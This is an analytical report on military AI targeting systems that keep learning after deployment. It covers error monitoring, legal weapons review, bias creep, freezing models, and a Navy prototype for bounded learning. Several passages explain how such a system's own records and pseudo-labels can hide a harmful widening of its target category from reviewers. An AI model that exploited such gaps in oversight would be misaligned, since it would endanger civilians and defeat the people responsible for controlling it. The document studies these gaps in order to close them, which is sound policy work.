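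Better tests can detect harmful changes with fewer labels. On three sets of tabular data, Prinster and colleagues' method took between 116 and 190 cases on average to detect a harmful change, while tracking errors directly took between 475 and 813. Both methods needed a label for each case soon after the prediction. Running an input-only test alongside Prinster and colleagues' method helped identify the cause. If only the test with labels raised an alarm, the inputs looked normal but their meaning had changed.

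Small groups require far more checking. If a group makes up 5 per cent of cases, checkers must verify about 9,600 non-targets at random to obtain 480 from that group. If they can recognise the group in advance, they can avoid this by checking only its members, such as ambulances. Monitoring 20 groups separately also increases the risk of false alarms, as repeated looks do. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. With a criterion strict enough to prevent this, checkers need about 870 cases per group.

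A very large error is much easier to find. If the false positive rate for ambulances rises from 5 to 50 per cent, a dozen verified ambulances will almost certainly reveal it. If ambulances were a twentieth of the traffic, the overall rate would rise only to 7.25 per cent, so somebody has to check the rate for ambulances separately.

### The labels that war supplies

After a strike, armies carry out battle damage assessment, often from aerial or satellite images, mainly to establish whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed. A burnt-out bakery van can therefore count as a successful hit, just as a burnt-out ammunition truck can. The images also show little of what happened under a roof, and if an army presumes that the dead were combatants, it can falsely label civilians as combatants when evidence is missing.

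Even accurate strike records would show only what share of attacks hit the wrong people or objects. Analysts cannot calculate the false positive rate from these records, because the records leave out the civilians the system correctly ignored.

Casualty reports often arrive late. If developers release a version every week and a report arrives after 60 days, the version that made the error is eight releases behind the current one. The army has to match each report to the version that was running at the time, or it will blame the current one. It also has to keep sites that nobody can visit in the count, marked as unknown.

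An army that verifies 20 non-targets a week would need 24 weeks to collect 480 and more than nine years to collect 9,600. A checkpoint on a road the army controls could verify 480 civilian trucks in about ten days if it inspected 50 trucks a day. The army has no comparable way to check people in territory held by the enemy. Monitoring there will probably depend on methods that don't use fresh labels, and these methods cannot show that a person's status has changed.

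### Which groups anyone can define

An army can compare error rates only for groups to which it can assign each case.

| Group | How to assign a case | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle type | From the picture | The model may have mistaken the type |
| District | From the coordinates | A large district can hide a badly affected village |
| Clothing | From a close, clear picture | The same jacket may mean different things in different places |
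| Disability | Seldom possible from sensor data | Finding out may require sensitive personal records |

The model's own classifications are a poor basis for grouping cases when measuring error rates. If the model labels some ambulances "military truck", they drop out of the ambulance group, and the error rate for the remaining ambulances looks deceptively low.

Harm can also depend on a combination of features. For example, the algorithm may make errors on canvas-covered trucks only at night in the hills. Checking every combination of four vehicle types, ten districts, and day or night would take 38,400 verified cases, at 480 for each of the 80 groups. An army therefore has to choose a few combinations in advance, preferably with advice from people who know how local civilians dress and travel. Analysts can also search past errors for patterns, but they need to test each pattern on new cases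 because some will appear by chance.

A fixed test set may be the most practical way to check performance on rare groups, because developers decide what goes into it. They can use a drone's height and angle to film volunteers who use wheelchairs or crutches, and get hundreds of verified pictures without collecting anyone's medical records. Staged pictures will differ from real ones, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the system will perform in the field than a bad one.

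### Monitoring that armed forces have described

The clearest public example comes from Project AMMO, the US Navy's programme for updating mine-hunting software. *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, a case study by Fiddler AI, one of the vendors, describes software that compares sensor images with the training data and sends alerts about inconsistencies. It also arranges images by similarity so that developers can look for changes in the model's behaviour and their causes. These tools mostly monitor the model's inputs. The case study gives no error rates and does not mention measuring them separately for different types of mine or seabed, for example.

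Kapusta and colleagues propose a framework in which confidence in any US Department of Defense AI system depends on continued checks while it is in service, but the framework does not describe existing practice. Project Maven's users noticed when an algorithm got worse in changing weather. This is also a form of monitoring, but it depends on someone seeing the errors.

The public accounts of AMMO and Maven contain no error rates by group. Mine-hunters could produce them more easily than most, because a diver or another vehicle can often go back and check whether a suspicious shape is a mine or a rock.

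## Legal review of a weapon that changes after approval

Monitoring can detect a change in a weapon only after it has happened, but a legal review is supposed to come first. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds the state, would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances".

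### What Article 36 requires and whom it binds

The article binds the parties to the Protocol. The United States is not a party, but its own review programme is older than the Protocol. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law, which binds states without a treaty, also requires reviews. In an Asser Institute paper, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) sees growing agreement on a basic duty to check that a weapon can be used lawfully. Other scholars find no customary duty to hold a review.

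Few states are known to conduct reviews, and most of those do not explain how. The Protocol prescribes no procedure. Some states may review a weapon only once, just before they adopt it, while Britain and Belgium review it at several stages. On a common reading, the reviewer considers the weapon's normal use as expected at the time of the review, and can attach conditions to an approval.

Reviewers traditionally examine the weapon itself, for example whether soldiers can direct it at a specific target. The people who carry out an attack decide whether that attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon takes over part of their work, so the weapons-law scholar William Boothby argues that reviewers must also check whether a state can obey the rules on targeting when it uses the weapon. The legal review therefore has to cover how often a model mistakes civilian trucks for military ones.

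States have not agreed how reliable a weapon must be. One proposal is that it should do at least as well as a trained human operator, and another ties the required reliability to the harm a failure would cause. A learning weapon has to keep meeting whichever standard the reviewer chose.

It is also unsettled whether a decision support system counts as a "means or method of warfare". If it does not, a program that draws up target lists could change every day without needing an Article 36 review.

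### When a modified weapon counts as new

States that conduct reviews generally treat a substantially modified weapon as a new one. Australia reviews "adaptations and modifications of existing weapons", and Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. These rules are easy to apply when engineers fit a new warhead, because that is a deliberate change made on a known date. On-board learning changes the weapon through thousands of small updates that nobody decides to make.

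Some researchers conclude that a learning weapon could invalidate its legal review as soon as it is used. Kwik considers this worry valid but often overstated, because changing individual parameters does not fundamentally alter how a model behaves. That is true of most single updates, but small updates can add up, as in the earlier example of ten civilian trucks.

### The argument for repeated reviews

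A popular proposal is to keep reviewing such a weapon after it enters service. Some legal scholars argue that this can satisfy Article 36, but only under a strict condition. Their argument has four steps:

1. A review must come before use. Study, development, acquisition and adoption all precede the battlefield, and the purpose of a review is to keep unlawful weapons off it.
2. A weapon that learns on board may acquire behaviour that nobody has reviewed. To rule this out in advance, a reviewer would have to predict what the weapon will encounter, how its software will change in response, and whether the result will still be lawful. That is probably impossible unless the learning is tightly limited.
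3. Later reviews can examine what the weapon has learned. But if they only look back, the weapon has already fought in an unreviewed state.
4. Each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next review.

Let $B_k$ be the set of behaviours that the weapon might plausibly show between review $k$ and the next one, and let $A$ be the set of lawful behaviours. The reviewer may approve the weapon only if

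$$B_k \subseteq A.$$

Faster learning makes $B_k$ larger, and more frequent reviews make it smaller.

The example of the ten trucks shows how demanding this is. The threshold starts at 5, and each civilian truck that scores 6 lowers it. Suppose the reviewer finds the error rate acceptable as long as the threshold is at least 4.6. The threshold is 4.62 after two trucks and 4.46 after three, so the army would need a new review after every second truck. Alternatively, engineers could make the software reject any update that takes the threshold below 4.6. One review could then cover the whole permitted range, as long as vehicles on the road resembled those in the tests.

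A neural network has no single number to limit in this way. Engineers can cap how far its parameters move, but a small movement may change how it scores canvas-covered trucks, while a larger one may change hardly any outputs. Nobody can test every permitted combination of a million parameters. In practice, the condition probably excludes most on-board learning of what a target looks like. Retraining and redeployment can meet the condition much more easily, because reviewers can examine each version before it goes out.

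The most disputable step is applying Article 36 to reviews after adoption. Kwik finds it hard to derive a continuing duty of review from the article's wording. But without such a duty, the first review has to cover everything the weapon will ever learn, which is impossible according to step 2. A state that rejects repeated reviews therefore makes on-board learning harder to justify.

### Better aim, closer fire and a wider category

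The same scholars try to keep the number of reviews manageable by distinguishing optimisation from modification. Optimisation means that a weapon gets better at a fixed goal without becoming more likely to act unlawfully. It requires no new review, though one may still be prudent. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or creates a new kind of risk, counts as modification and does require one.

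Suppose a weapon learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle. It attacks the same vehicles as before and misses less often, so the change is optimisation. The weapon can confirm the improvement because it can usually detect whether a shot hit.

Now suppose the weapon learns that trucks are easier to hit when they slow down beside a market. Its goal is the same and its hit rate rises, but shoppers are in more danger. The weapon needs a new review, unless its designers prevented the change by forbidding it to fire within, say, 100 metres of a person. That limit protects only the people the system detects. If it fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, it can fire 20 metres from someone in a wheelchair and log the area as clear.

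In the third case, an update widens the range of trucks that the system treats as military. It raises the scores of canvas-covered trucks, including those that belong to farmers. The stated goal is still "attack military trucks", but the update has changed which trucks that phrase covers in practice. Farmers who were safe before are now exposed to attack, so the update should count as a modification.

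The system's own records would make the change look like optimisation. It finds more "military trucks" than before, with greater confidence, and it records no extra mistakes because its pseudo-labels determine what counts as a mistake. If a new review takes place only when recorded mistakes increase, the change will not trigger one.

A frozen copy of the model kept on board would classify these trucks differently from the updated model. But the results would also differ if the enemy had started covering its trucks with canvas and the update was correct. The system can detect on its own that its target category has widened, but establishing whether the wider category is still lawful requires ground truth. The cautious rule is to require a review whenever learning adds to the kinds of object the weapon flags. Most useful updates to target recognition would then need a review, leaving mainly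 aiming and navigation to be optimised without one.

In 2018, Boothby considered it legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and civilian objects more reliably, but unacceptable for it to learn to loosen preset limits that reflect targeting law. For cases in between, he wanted testing to establish how the learning is limited and whether every possible result would comply with the law.

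The distinction between updates that improve a weapon's performance and updates that degrade it is clear in principle, but a single update can do both, for example by making a classifier better at recognising ambulances and worse at recognising tractors.

Engineers could build a version of Boothby's contrast into the weapon. They could keep the approved model frozen, run the learning model beside it, and let the weapon attack only what both models flag. Learning could then only remove targets. For bystanders, the weapon would count a person as present if either model detects one. This design has a major military disadvantage, because the weapon would still miss any target whose camouflage hides it from the frozen model.

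### A thousand weapons and few reviewers

If 1,000 drones each learn from their own flights, an army soon has 1,000 different models to review. Few people have both the legal and technical knowledge to do this, and they may be unable to reach a weapon during combat.

Automated tests would make it easier to check many drones, since a computer can run the same labelled pictures through every model. But testing errors also add up across a fleet. Suppose the false positive rate is still 5 per cent in 900 drones but has risen to 8 per cent in another 100. A test on 480 verified non-targets, as calculated in the previous section, detects such a rise 80 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. On average, it would catch 80 of the 100 worse drones and return 20 to service. It would also ground 45 drones whose error rate had not risen, leaving the few experts with 125 cases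 to investigate.

One option is to have each weapon report what it has learned, so that reviewers examine only those that have changed in a legally important way. This could work for changes in aim or firing distance. If the weapon has widened a target category, however, its report can show only that it now flags different trucks, and someone still has to find out what those trucks are.

States could also pool their knowledge. Britain has convened a forum on weapon reviews, and Argentina has suggested that exchanges between states could lead to common standards. Pooling knowledge would help countries with few experts of their own, but it would not put a reviewer at the front to check a weapon that has changed in use.

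An expiry date could deal with the problem of access. The weapon would reload its last approved version after a set number of hours or updates, even if it had lost contact with its base. However, a weapon that was out of contact would lose what it had learned while no developer could send it a replacement.

### Iterative assessment

Kwik responds to these difficulties by treating every approval as provisional. In his invented example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation. A pattern in the local traditional clothing causes the error, but only when a drone sees it from a particular angle, and extensive testing did not uncover the problem. The model does not change during the month, so rules that require a new review after a modification would not apply, even though people now know that the weapon has an important flaw.

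Under what Kwik calls iterative review, the legal assessment continues after the weapon enters service. The army actively collects data on the weapon's performance, and reviewers can revise an approval without long delay. In the drone case, they might ban the drone's use in regions where people commonly wear such clothing. Commercial software and drug certification already work similarly.

Kwik expects such a revision to take longer than the month in which the civilians died, so commanders also have to act on early signs. A platoon that sees one mistaken attack may dismiss it as an accident, but reports from several platoons would reveal a pattern. Kwik considers it reasonable for a commander to then stop using the drones, launch them only after surveillance has found no local civilians in the area, or use them only to stop counterattacks where no civilians are present. He would fault a commander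 who merely checked that nobody nearby was wearing distinctive clothing, because nobody has yet established that clothing is the cause.

He presents all this as best practice, not as something the law already requires. Iterative assessment takes time, money and staff, but he suggests that states could reduce the burden by requiring manufacturers to build in monitoring, including logs of every input and output. It is also less ambitious than the four-step argument, because it is meant to keep accidents from recurring and will not prevent every first one.

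On-board learning weakens the protection that iterative assessment provides. Kwik notes that a fault in one platoon's drones is a reason for other platoons to act if their drones run on the same underlying algorithm. But once each drone has learned separately, the fault may be absent or worse in another platoon's drones, and further learning may have changed the drone that made the error by the time the reports arrive. Iterative assessment works best with models that stay frozen between releases, because a finding about one drone then applies to all others with the same version.

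### How growing bias bears on the rules of attack

SIPRI points out in its legal analysis that no treaty provision or customary rule of the law of armed conflict mentions bias. Bias matters legally because of the errors it causes. If a system mistakes civilians or their property for targets, the main issue is distinction. If it fails to notice civilians near a target, the main issue is proportionality. In both cases, the attacker may also have failed to take the required precautions.

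In the earlier example of two districts, bias creep made the system wrongly flag far more civilian trucks in the hills than by the river. Whether an attack on one of those trucks violates the rule of distinction depends partly on what the attacker could have foreseen. Some experts think the law gives armies wide discretion in describing their targets. According to SIPRI, that discretion does not cover an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable and systematic errors. Bias creep can therefore change the legal answer during a campaign. At launch, nobody may have had reason to expect a gap between the districts, but once monitoring has shown one of nine percentage points, further errors in the hills are foreseeable.

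Proportionality depends on an estimate of civilian harm, and bias can make that estimate too low. SIPRI mentions systems that infer the presence of civilians from phone activity. Suppose 20 civilians live within the blast area of a planned strike in a village with few phones. When first activated, the system estimates 15. After several updates dominated by data from cities, where nearly everyone has a phone, it estimates 8. A commander who expects 8 civilian casualties might approve a strike that would be plainly excessive if 20 were expected.

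The commander has not necessarily broken the rule on proportionality, because the test is what a person could reasonably have expected at the time. But the duty to take precautions also applies to earlier choices. In SIPRI's view, excluding parts of the population from the data would itself show a failure to meet that duty. Negligence may be enough, even if no one intended the harm. SIPRI also concludes that users breach the duty to take precautions, rather than the rule of distinction, if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or verifying the target further.

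Participants in SIPRI's workshop discussed a weapon that recognised surrender by two arms raised above the head, and warned that people in some cultures may use other gestures. Surrender is also rare in the data, so a model that keeps learning from ordinary combat could lose its ability to recognise even raised arms.

The legal ban on "adverse distinction" comes closer to addressing bias directly. It forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion against people in a warring party's power, such as prisoners. States and scholars have not settled whether it also applies to attacks, and SIPRI wants states to clarify their positions. If it does apply, a system whose errors increasingly fall on one ethnic group could violate it even while its average accuracy improved.

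### Verifying a target with a model nobody has examined

Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. When they use a decision support system, they can do this without knowing the model's current state if they have independent evidence about the target. An allegation mentioned in War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) illustrates the need for such evidence. An American strike on a school during the war in Iran is said to have relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people who checked it did not catch the error.

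Nobody checks each target after an autonomous weapon is activated, so a commander who does not know how the current model behaves may be unable to meet this duty.

The legal duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon. If the army could have sent the drone out with a frozen model, the commander's ignorance of how the model changed in flight was avoidable. This weakens a possible defence of such weapons, which is that nobody can examine a model while it is changing in flight, and that the law demands only what is feasible and judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. Kwik notes that, according to many commentators, using an opaque system without any attempt to understand it clearly violates the law.

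The commander needs a credible limit on the errors of the model that is running now, not knowledge of its parameters, which no commander has even for a frozen model. A reviewed cap on learning could provide that limit, as could a requirement that a frozen model confirm every target. Without such a limit, the commander has to rely on restricting the weapon's targets and surroundings, for example to warships in waters that civilian vessels have left. Most of the experts whom SIPRI consulted would similarly restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to places without a civilian population.

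Responsibility is also harder to assign when nobody knows how the model has changed. Kwik explains that criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind, which prosecutors cannot establish if the commander did not know of the risk. The state may still have negligently breached its duty to take precautions. Once a commander has received reports of errors, however, continuing to use the system becomes unreasonable. This gives careless armies a reason not to collect such reports, which is a good argument for making collection compulsory. It also suggests that the officials who allowed the weapon to learn without limits should bear part of the responsibility.

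### American and British rules on retesting

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a new senior review of autonomous weapons that have changed substantially. Changes to a weapon's algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can all trigger this review if they are large enough "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved", in the wording that Kwik quotes.

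For a weapon that learns on board, a lot depends on how officials describe the approved scope. If they approve one fixed version, learning may soon take the weapon outside that scope, but if they approve a weapon "that adapts to local vehicles", almost any change could fall within it. The clause gives no measure of "substantially", so a cautious official would write the permitted range of learning into the approval.

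The directive may soon change. In a mid-2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which was approved in April 2026 but is unpublished. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It includes a call for clear ethical guidelines but not the guidelines themselves. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

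Reviews of counter-drone weapons are becoming faster. Under a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon later issued a corrected copy of the memo, so the details may differ (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The ban on repeated reviews saves time with little downside when a system is fixed, but if the system learns, someone would first have to examine it to find out whether a material change had occurred.

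The UK's main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), which gives directions on quality, safety and security throughout a system's life. The ministry still called it the principal framework in a 2025 report, and there appears to be no later edition. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that some officials are considering whether to drop a related safeguard, the requirement that humans always choose the targets.

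Britain's rule on repeating a legal review, set out in separate 2016 guidance, is stricter on paper than the American clause on senior reviews. An update that adds canvas-covered trucks to what a drone will attack changes the drone's capability, so it should lead to a new British review. In both countries, someone would first have to notice the update, and under the American directive officials could still decide that the difference was not substantial.

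## Proposals to ban or limit learning after activation

Some proposals restrict updates because an army may not notice that one has changed what a weapon attacks. States could ban weapons that learn after activation, freeze each weapon's model during a mission and replace it only with approved versions, or let the model learn within limits that engineers set beforehand.

### From unpredictability to a ban

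The most developed case for a ban comes from the ICRC, which starts from a much older rule. Customary law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To direct a weapon and limit its effects, users must be able to predict those effects with reasonable certainty.
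2. To predict them, users must understand the weapon's sensors, the description of a target that triggers a strike, and the ways in which the weapon can fail.
3. If machine learning changes how the weapon works after an attack has begun, the weapon may apply force in circumstances that the user did not foresee.
4. Such a weapon is therefore likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and a treaty should prohibit it.

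The ICRC compares the use of a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to blind firing.

Step 3 is the most debatable, because a weapon can change and still be predictable. If no update can raise its false positive rate from 5 per cent to more than 5.5, a commander can plan for 5.5. The argument therefore supports a ban on learning without reliable limits, and on all learning only if nobody can set such limits for a neural network. In the experiments on civilian image models, many methods collapsed over long periods of use, which supports the ICRC's argument, but the results are less clear for a one-hour mission.

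The ICRC also cites history to argue for acting early. It considers the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers among the most successful because armies had not yet fielded those weapons. States restricted landmines in 1980 and 1996 before most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, and some military powers still refuse to give them up. No weapon is publicly known to learn its targets during an attack, so a ban today would probably not force any army to scrap equipment.

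A ban on a weapon nobody has fielded would be based on predicted rather than recorded harm, and it could rule out useful designs. For example, a drone might learn during a flight that the local ambulances are green and stop flagging them as targets. Supporters of a ban can reply that developers could train the next version to do the same that evening. The ban would then prevent only improvements made during a mission, though those improvements could save the people in an ambulance.

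### How much learning the ban would reach

The ICRC requires a new legal review if learning affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, which suggests that it is less concerned about other kinds of learning. But its proposed treaty rule is about unpredictability, and the ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable weapons, without distinguishing frozen models from those that keep learning. The table applies the proposed rule to five cases.

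| System | Would the ban apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A drone learns in flight which trucks look military | Very probably |
| A drone learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle | Only if users can no longer predict where its shots will land |
| A drone learns a route that saves fuel | Probably not, unless the route changes what it might strike |
| A weapon has a frozen model too opaque for anyone to predict | Yes, although it learns nothing |
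| A decision support system learns from analysts' approvals | No, because the ICRC's proposal covers only autonomous weapons |

The largest gap is in the last row. The targeting software with a public record of frequent updates is decision support, such as Project Maven, and a treaty that used the ICRC's terms would not cover it.

A ban or limit would also be hard to verify. An army cannot tell from a rival's strikes whether the rival's drones are learning, so it may fear that only honest states would comply. States have largely kept to the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system either, but a laser that blinds people leaves evidence in its victims, which a learning model does not.

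A state can at least check whether the model in its own drones changed during flight. Before launch, a program calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every parameter in the model. If the drone returns, the program calculates the hash again, and any change in the parameters will almost certainly produce a different string. The calculation should also include the stored examples, the threshold and the target list. For a drone that explodes on its target, engineers would have to rely on memory that the software cannot overwrite in flight.

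### Freezing the model during a mission

A narrower rule would allow retraining but forbid on-board learning. The model would stay frozen from activation until the mission ends. Developers would then train a new version on the recordings, and somebody would approve it before the next launch. A decision support system has no missions in this sense, so its model would stay frozen between releases. The main advantage is that test results would apply to the model in use. An army would also keep most of the benefit of new data.

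The rule needs version records that identify the parameters, the stored examples, the threshold, the target list, the training data, the test results and the person who approved the release. If any of these is missing, even going back to an earlier version (a rollback) can do harm. Suppose the old model used a threshold of 0.7 and the new one, which gives lower scores, uses 0.5. The new model turns out to be faulty, and a technician restores the old parameters but leaves the threshold at 0.5. On the road with 900 civilian trucks, the restored model would flag 180 of them instead of 45.

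In a staged release, a new version first runs on a few drones while the old version still makes the decisions, and the software records what the new one would have flagged. If the results look good, the army gives the new version control in an area without civilians, and then releases it to the whole fleet. This limits the harm from a bad version, but testing on rare objects is slow. If the first drones see two ambulances a day between them, checkers need six days to collect a dozen sightings, which is enough to find only a very large error.

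An army cannot roll back the software on a drone that has lost contact with its base, but it can set an expiry date beforehand, after which the software can no longer attack. An expiry date also makes the army retest a frozen model that may have gone out of date. However, if an approval expires in the middle of a battle, commanders lose the use of the system, and they will be tempted to renew the approval without reviewing it. It may be better to let an expired version keep working with narrower permissions, for example only against incoming missiles.

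### Approving a new version every few days

Frequent releases give approvers less time to review each version and more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one candidate version in 20 has a serious new fault, and tests catch 80 per cent of these faults. About one version in 100 would then be released with one. An army that releases a version every three days makes about 122 releases a year and should expect slightly more than one faulty version annually. With a release every 90 days, it should expect one faulty version in about 25 years.

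This comparison makes the faster schedule look worse than it is if the next release removes the fault. A faulty version would then run for three days in the faster army and 90 in the slower one, and both would spend 1 per cent of their time with a faulty model. But new versions usually start from the parameters and data of the previous one, so they can inherit its faults. If it takes 30 days to discover a fault and remove it from every later version, the faster army spends about 37 days a year with a faulty model and the slower one about one day. Hurried tests would make this worse, because three times as many faults would get through if the tests caught 40 per cent of them instead of 80.

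Approvers can also miss a decline in performance when each version is only slightly worse than the last. Suppose each version raises the false positive rate by 0.3 percentage points. Under the formula used earlier for monitoring, testers would need about 42,000 verified non-targets to detect the first increase, from 5.0 to 5.3 per cent. After ten versions the rate would be 8 per cent, and they would need only about 480 to detect the difference from the original. Testers should therefore compare each candidate with the version that passed the full review, as well as with its predecessor.

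Human approval can probably stay meaningful with a new version every three days if people spend their time deciding which tests a version must pass and computers run those tests on every candidate. Without such tests, a person who signs for each version does little more than the analysts who approved targets in 20 seconds.

### Outdated databases and outdated models

Freezing a model can also lead to civilian deaths, because the system can become outdated. The best-known strike that officials have blamed on old target data is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. According to the official American explanation, planners wanted to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had the wrong location, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. China rejected this explanation. The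 allegation about the American strike on a school in Iran in 2026 also concerns outdated data, but it does not specify which data or how they influenced the attack.

Both cases appear to involve an old database, which is different from an old model. A database records facts, such as the address of an embassy, while a model contains a learned rule for recognising things, such as the shape of a truck. Even a fully up-to-date image model would not have saved the embassy, because the building looked as it should and only the record was wrong. An army can also have correct addresses and still use a model that was not trained on the enemy's new camouflage or a new type of ambulance. No public investigation appears to have blamed a strike on a model that developers had failed to retrain.

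The ICRC reads the law as requiring commanders to use timely and up-to-date information, which they should collect and analyse until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Armies therefore already have a legal reason to correct databases quickly, and a rule that freezes the model could still allow this. Staff could add a school to the list of protected sites without waiting for a new model, because that change can only remove targets. Adding a target would still require the usual approval.

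For models, the choice is how long to wait between updates. Suppose a frozen model's false positive rate rises by $r$ percentage points a day as the world changes, and an update brings it back down. Each update also carries a risk $c$, the chance of a fault times the extra error it causes and the days it lasts. With $T$ days between updates, the average extra error is

$$\frac{rT}{2} + \frac{c}{T}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r}}.$$

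Take a fault in one update out of 100 that adds 10 points for 30 days, so that $c$ is 3.

| Rise in the frozen model's error | Best interval between updates |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 points a day | 3.5 days |
| 0.05 points a day | 11 days |
| 0.005 points a day | 35 days |

In the middle row, updating every 11 days adds about half a point of error on average, while freezing the model for a year adds about nine. These numbers are invented, and an army would struggle to measure $r$ without fresh ground truth. But even in the first row, where the world changes very fast, the best interval between updates is days, not seconds. Concern about outdated systems is therefore a strong reason to retrain and redeploy them, but it supports on-board learning only where conditions change within a mission or a system stays out of contact for weeks.

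### A navy prototype for learning within bounds

On-board learning might still be acceptable if engineers could limit what the system learns. At a US Navy research centre, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) designed a way to do this, described in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*. They intended it for tracking activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships, not for finding targets.

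The design uses several image classifiers, each trained on different data. A manager program, itself a neural network, gives each classifier's answer a weight that depends on signs of trustworthiness, such as how closely the new picture resembles that classifier's training data. Every classifier has two sets of parameters. The active set keeps learning, and a reserved set stays fixed until the software replaces it with the active one. It may do so only if all of these conditions hold:

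1. A human supervisor approves, or somebody has switched off the requirement for approval.
2. The new parameters meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The old parameters fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and somebody has told the system to maximise performance.

A monitor checks whether the system meets its requirements and uses a set of test images to detect forgetting. It can alert users, trigger retraining or shut the system down. Another part of the design is meant to predict future conditions and certify that the system will still meet its requirements for a certain period.

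If the first condition, human approval, is switched on, the system is a very fast form of approved updating. Without it, the system learns on board, and the other two conditions have to provide all the protection. The standards are weakest for new pictures because, as Goodman and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can directly measure accuracy on live data. The system relies instead on confidence and similar signs, but a model can be confident and wrong. It also adds pictures it has labelled confidently to its own training data and can group uncertain ones into new categories. A weapon with that ability could create a new type of target, so its designers would at least have to lock the list of categories.

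The experiments used small grey pictures of rotated handwritten digits. The researchers trained one classifier on 80 digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. On 1,000 test pictures, it scored 100 per cent for digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent for those rotated by 90 to 120. In separate trials, they trained networks to reproduce pictures from a set range of angles. These networks made larger errors the further a new picture lay outside that range, so a large error can be a sign that the data have changed.

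The team then tested the adaptive system, starting with classifiers trained on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees and averaging three runs of each set-up. Retraining made no significant difference in what the team calls quickly changing data, where the digits rotated by 10 degrees at each step. In the slowly changing data, retraining with fast replacement kept accuracy higher and let the system handle a wider range of angles. The monitor raised an alarm about the version with slow replacement and the one without retraining because their confidence had fallen.

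Speed alone may not explain why adaptation failed in one trial and worked in the other, because the "slow" data changed by 5 to 20 degrees per step, a range that includes the 10 degrees of the "quick" data. The paper also leaves the evaluation of the predicting and certifying parts to future work, and a reviewer would need these parts to decide whether a weapon will stay within its limits until the next inspection. The prototype is therefore evidence that engineers can build the gates, but not that the gates would keep a learning weapon lawful.

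Limits can also apply to what the weapon does, not just to how it learns. The ICRC wants states to restrict the area, duration and number of strikes of any autonomous weapon they do not ban. If a drone can fire only twice, it can make at most two wrong strikes, even if its model fails completely. A thousand such drones could still make 2,000, so a cap on strikes can back up limits on learning but cannot replace them.

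### Two civilian rules for software that keeps learning

Civilian regulators already have rules for software that changes after approval. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn once on the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. This is the feedback loop from the two-district example. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not bind the developer of a targeting algorithm.

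The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to medical software in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will retrain and test the software, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

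| | EU rule on feedback loops | FDA plan for changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it controls | A harmful effect of learning | The changes themselves and the tests they must pass |
| Who judges each update | Mostly the developer | The manufacturer, by the method the FDA authorised |
| What it would add to military practice | A duty to look for bias creep | A written limit on what an update may change |

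An army could write a similar plan for a truck detector. It might allow retraining for snow, require a false positive rate of no more than 5 per cent in every district, and forbid any new category of target. Such a plan would suit a detector updated every few days, because reviewers would set the tests once and could then reject any version that failed. It would also define "substantial change".

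The comparison with medical software has limits. A hospital can often check a scan against a biopsy, but an army may never learn who was in a truck. Enemy forces may also change their appearance to mislead the software, which tumours do not do. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas armed forces usually review their own weapons. An advance plan for a targeting system therefore works best if a separate body holds the test data and the developers never see them.

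### Learning and bias in the draft international text

Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty framework for restricting particular weapons, have covered both limits on learning and measures against bias. In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons cannot significantly modify their mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It also asked them to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, and to prevent or mitigate unintended bias, including bias in data sets.

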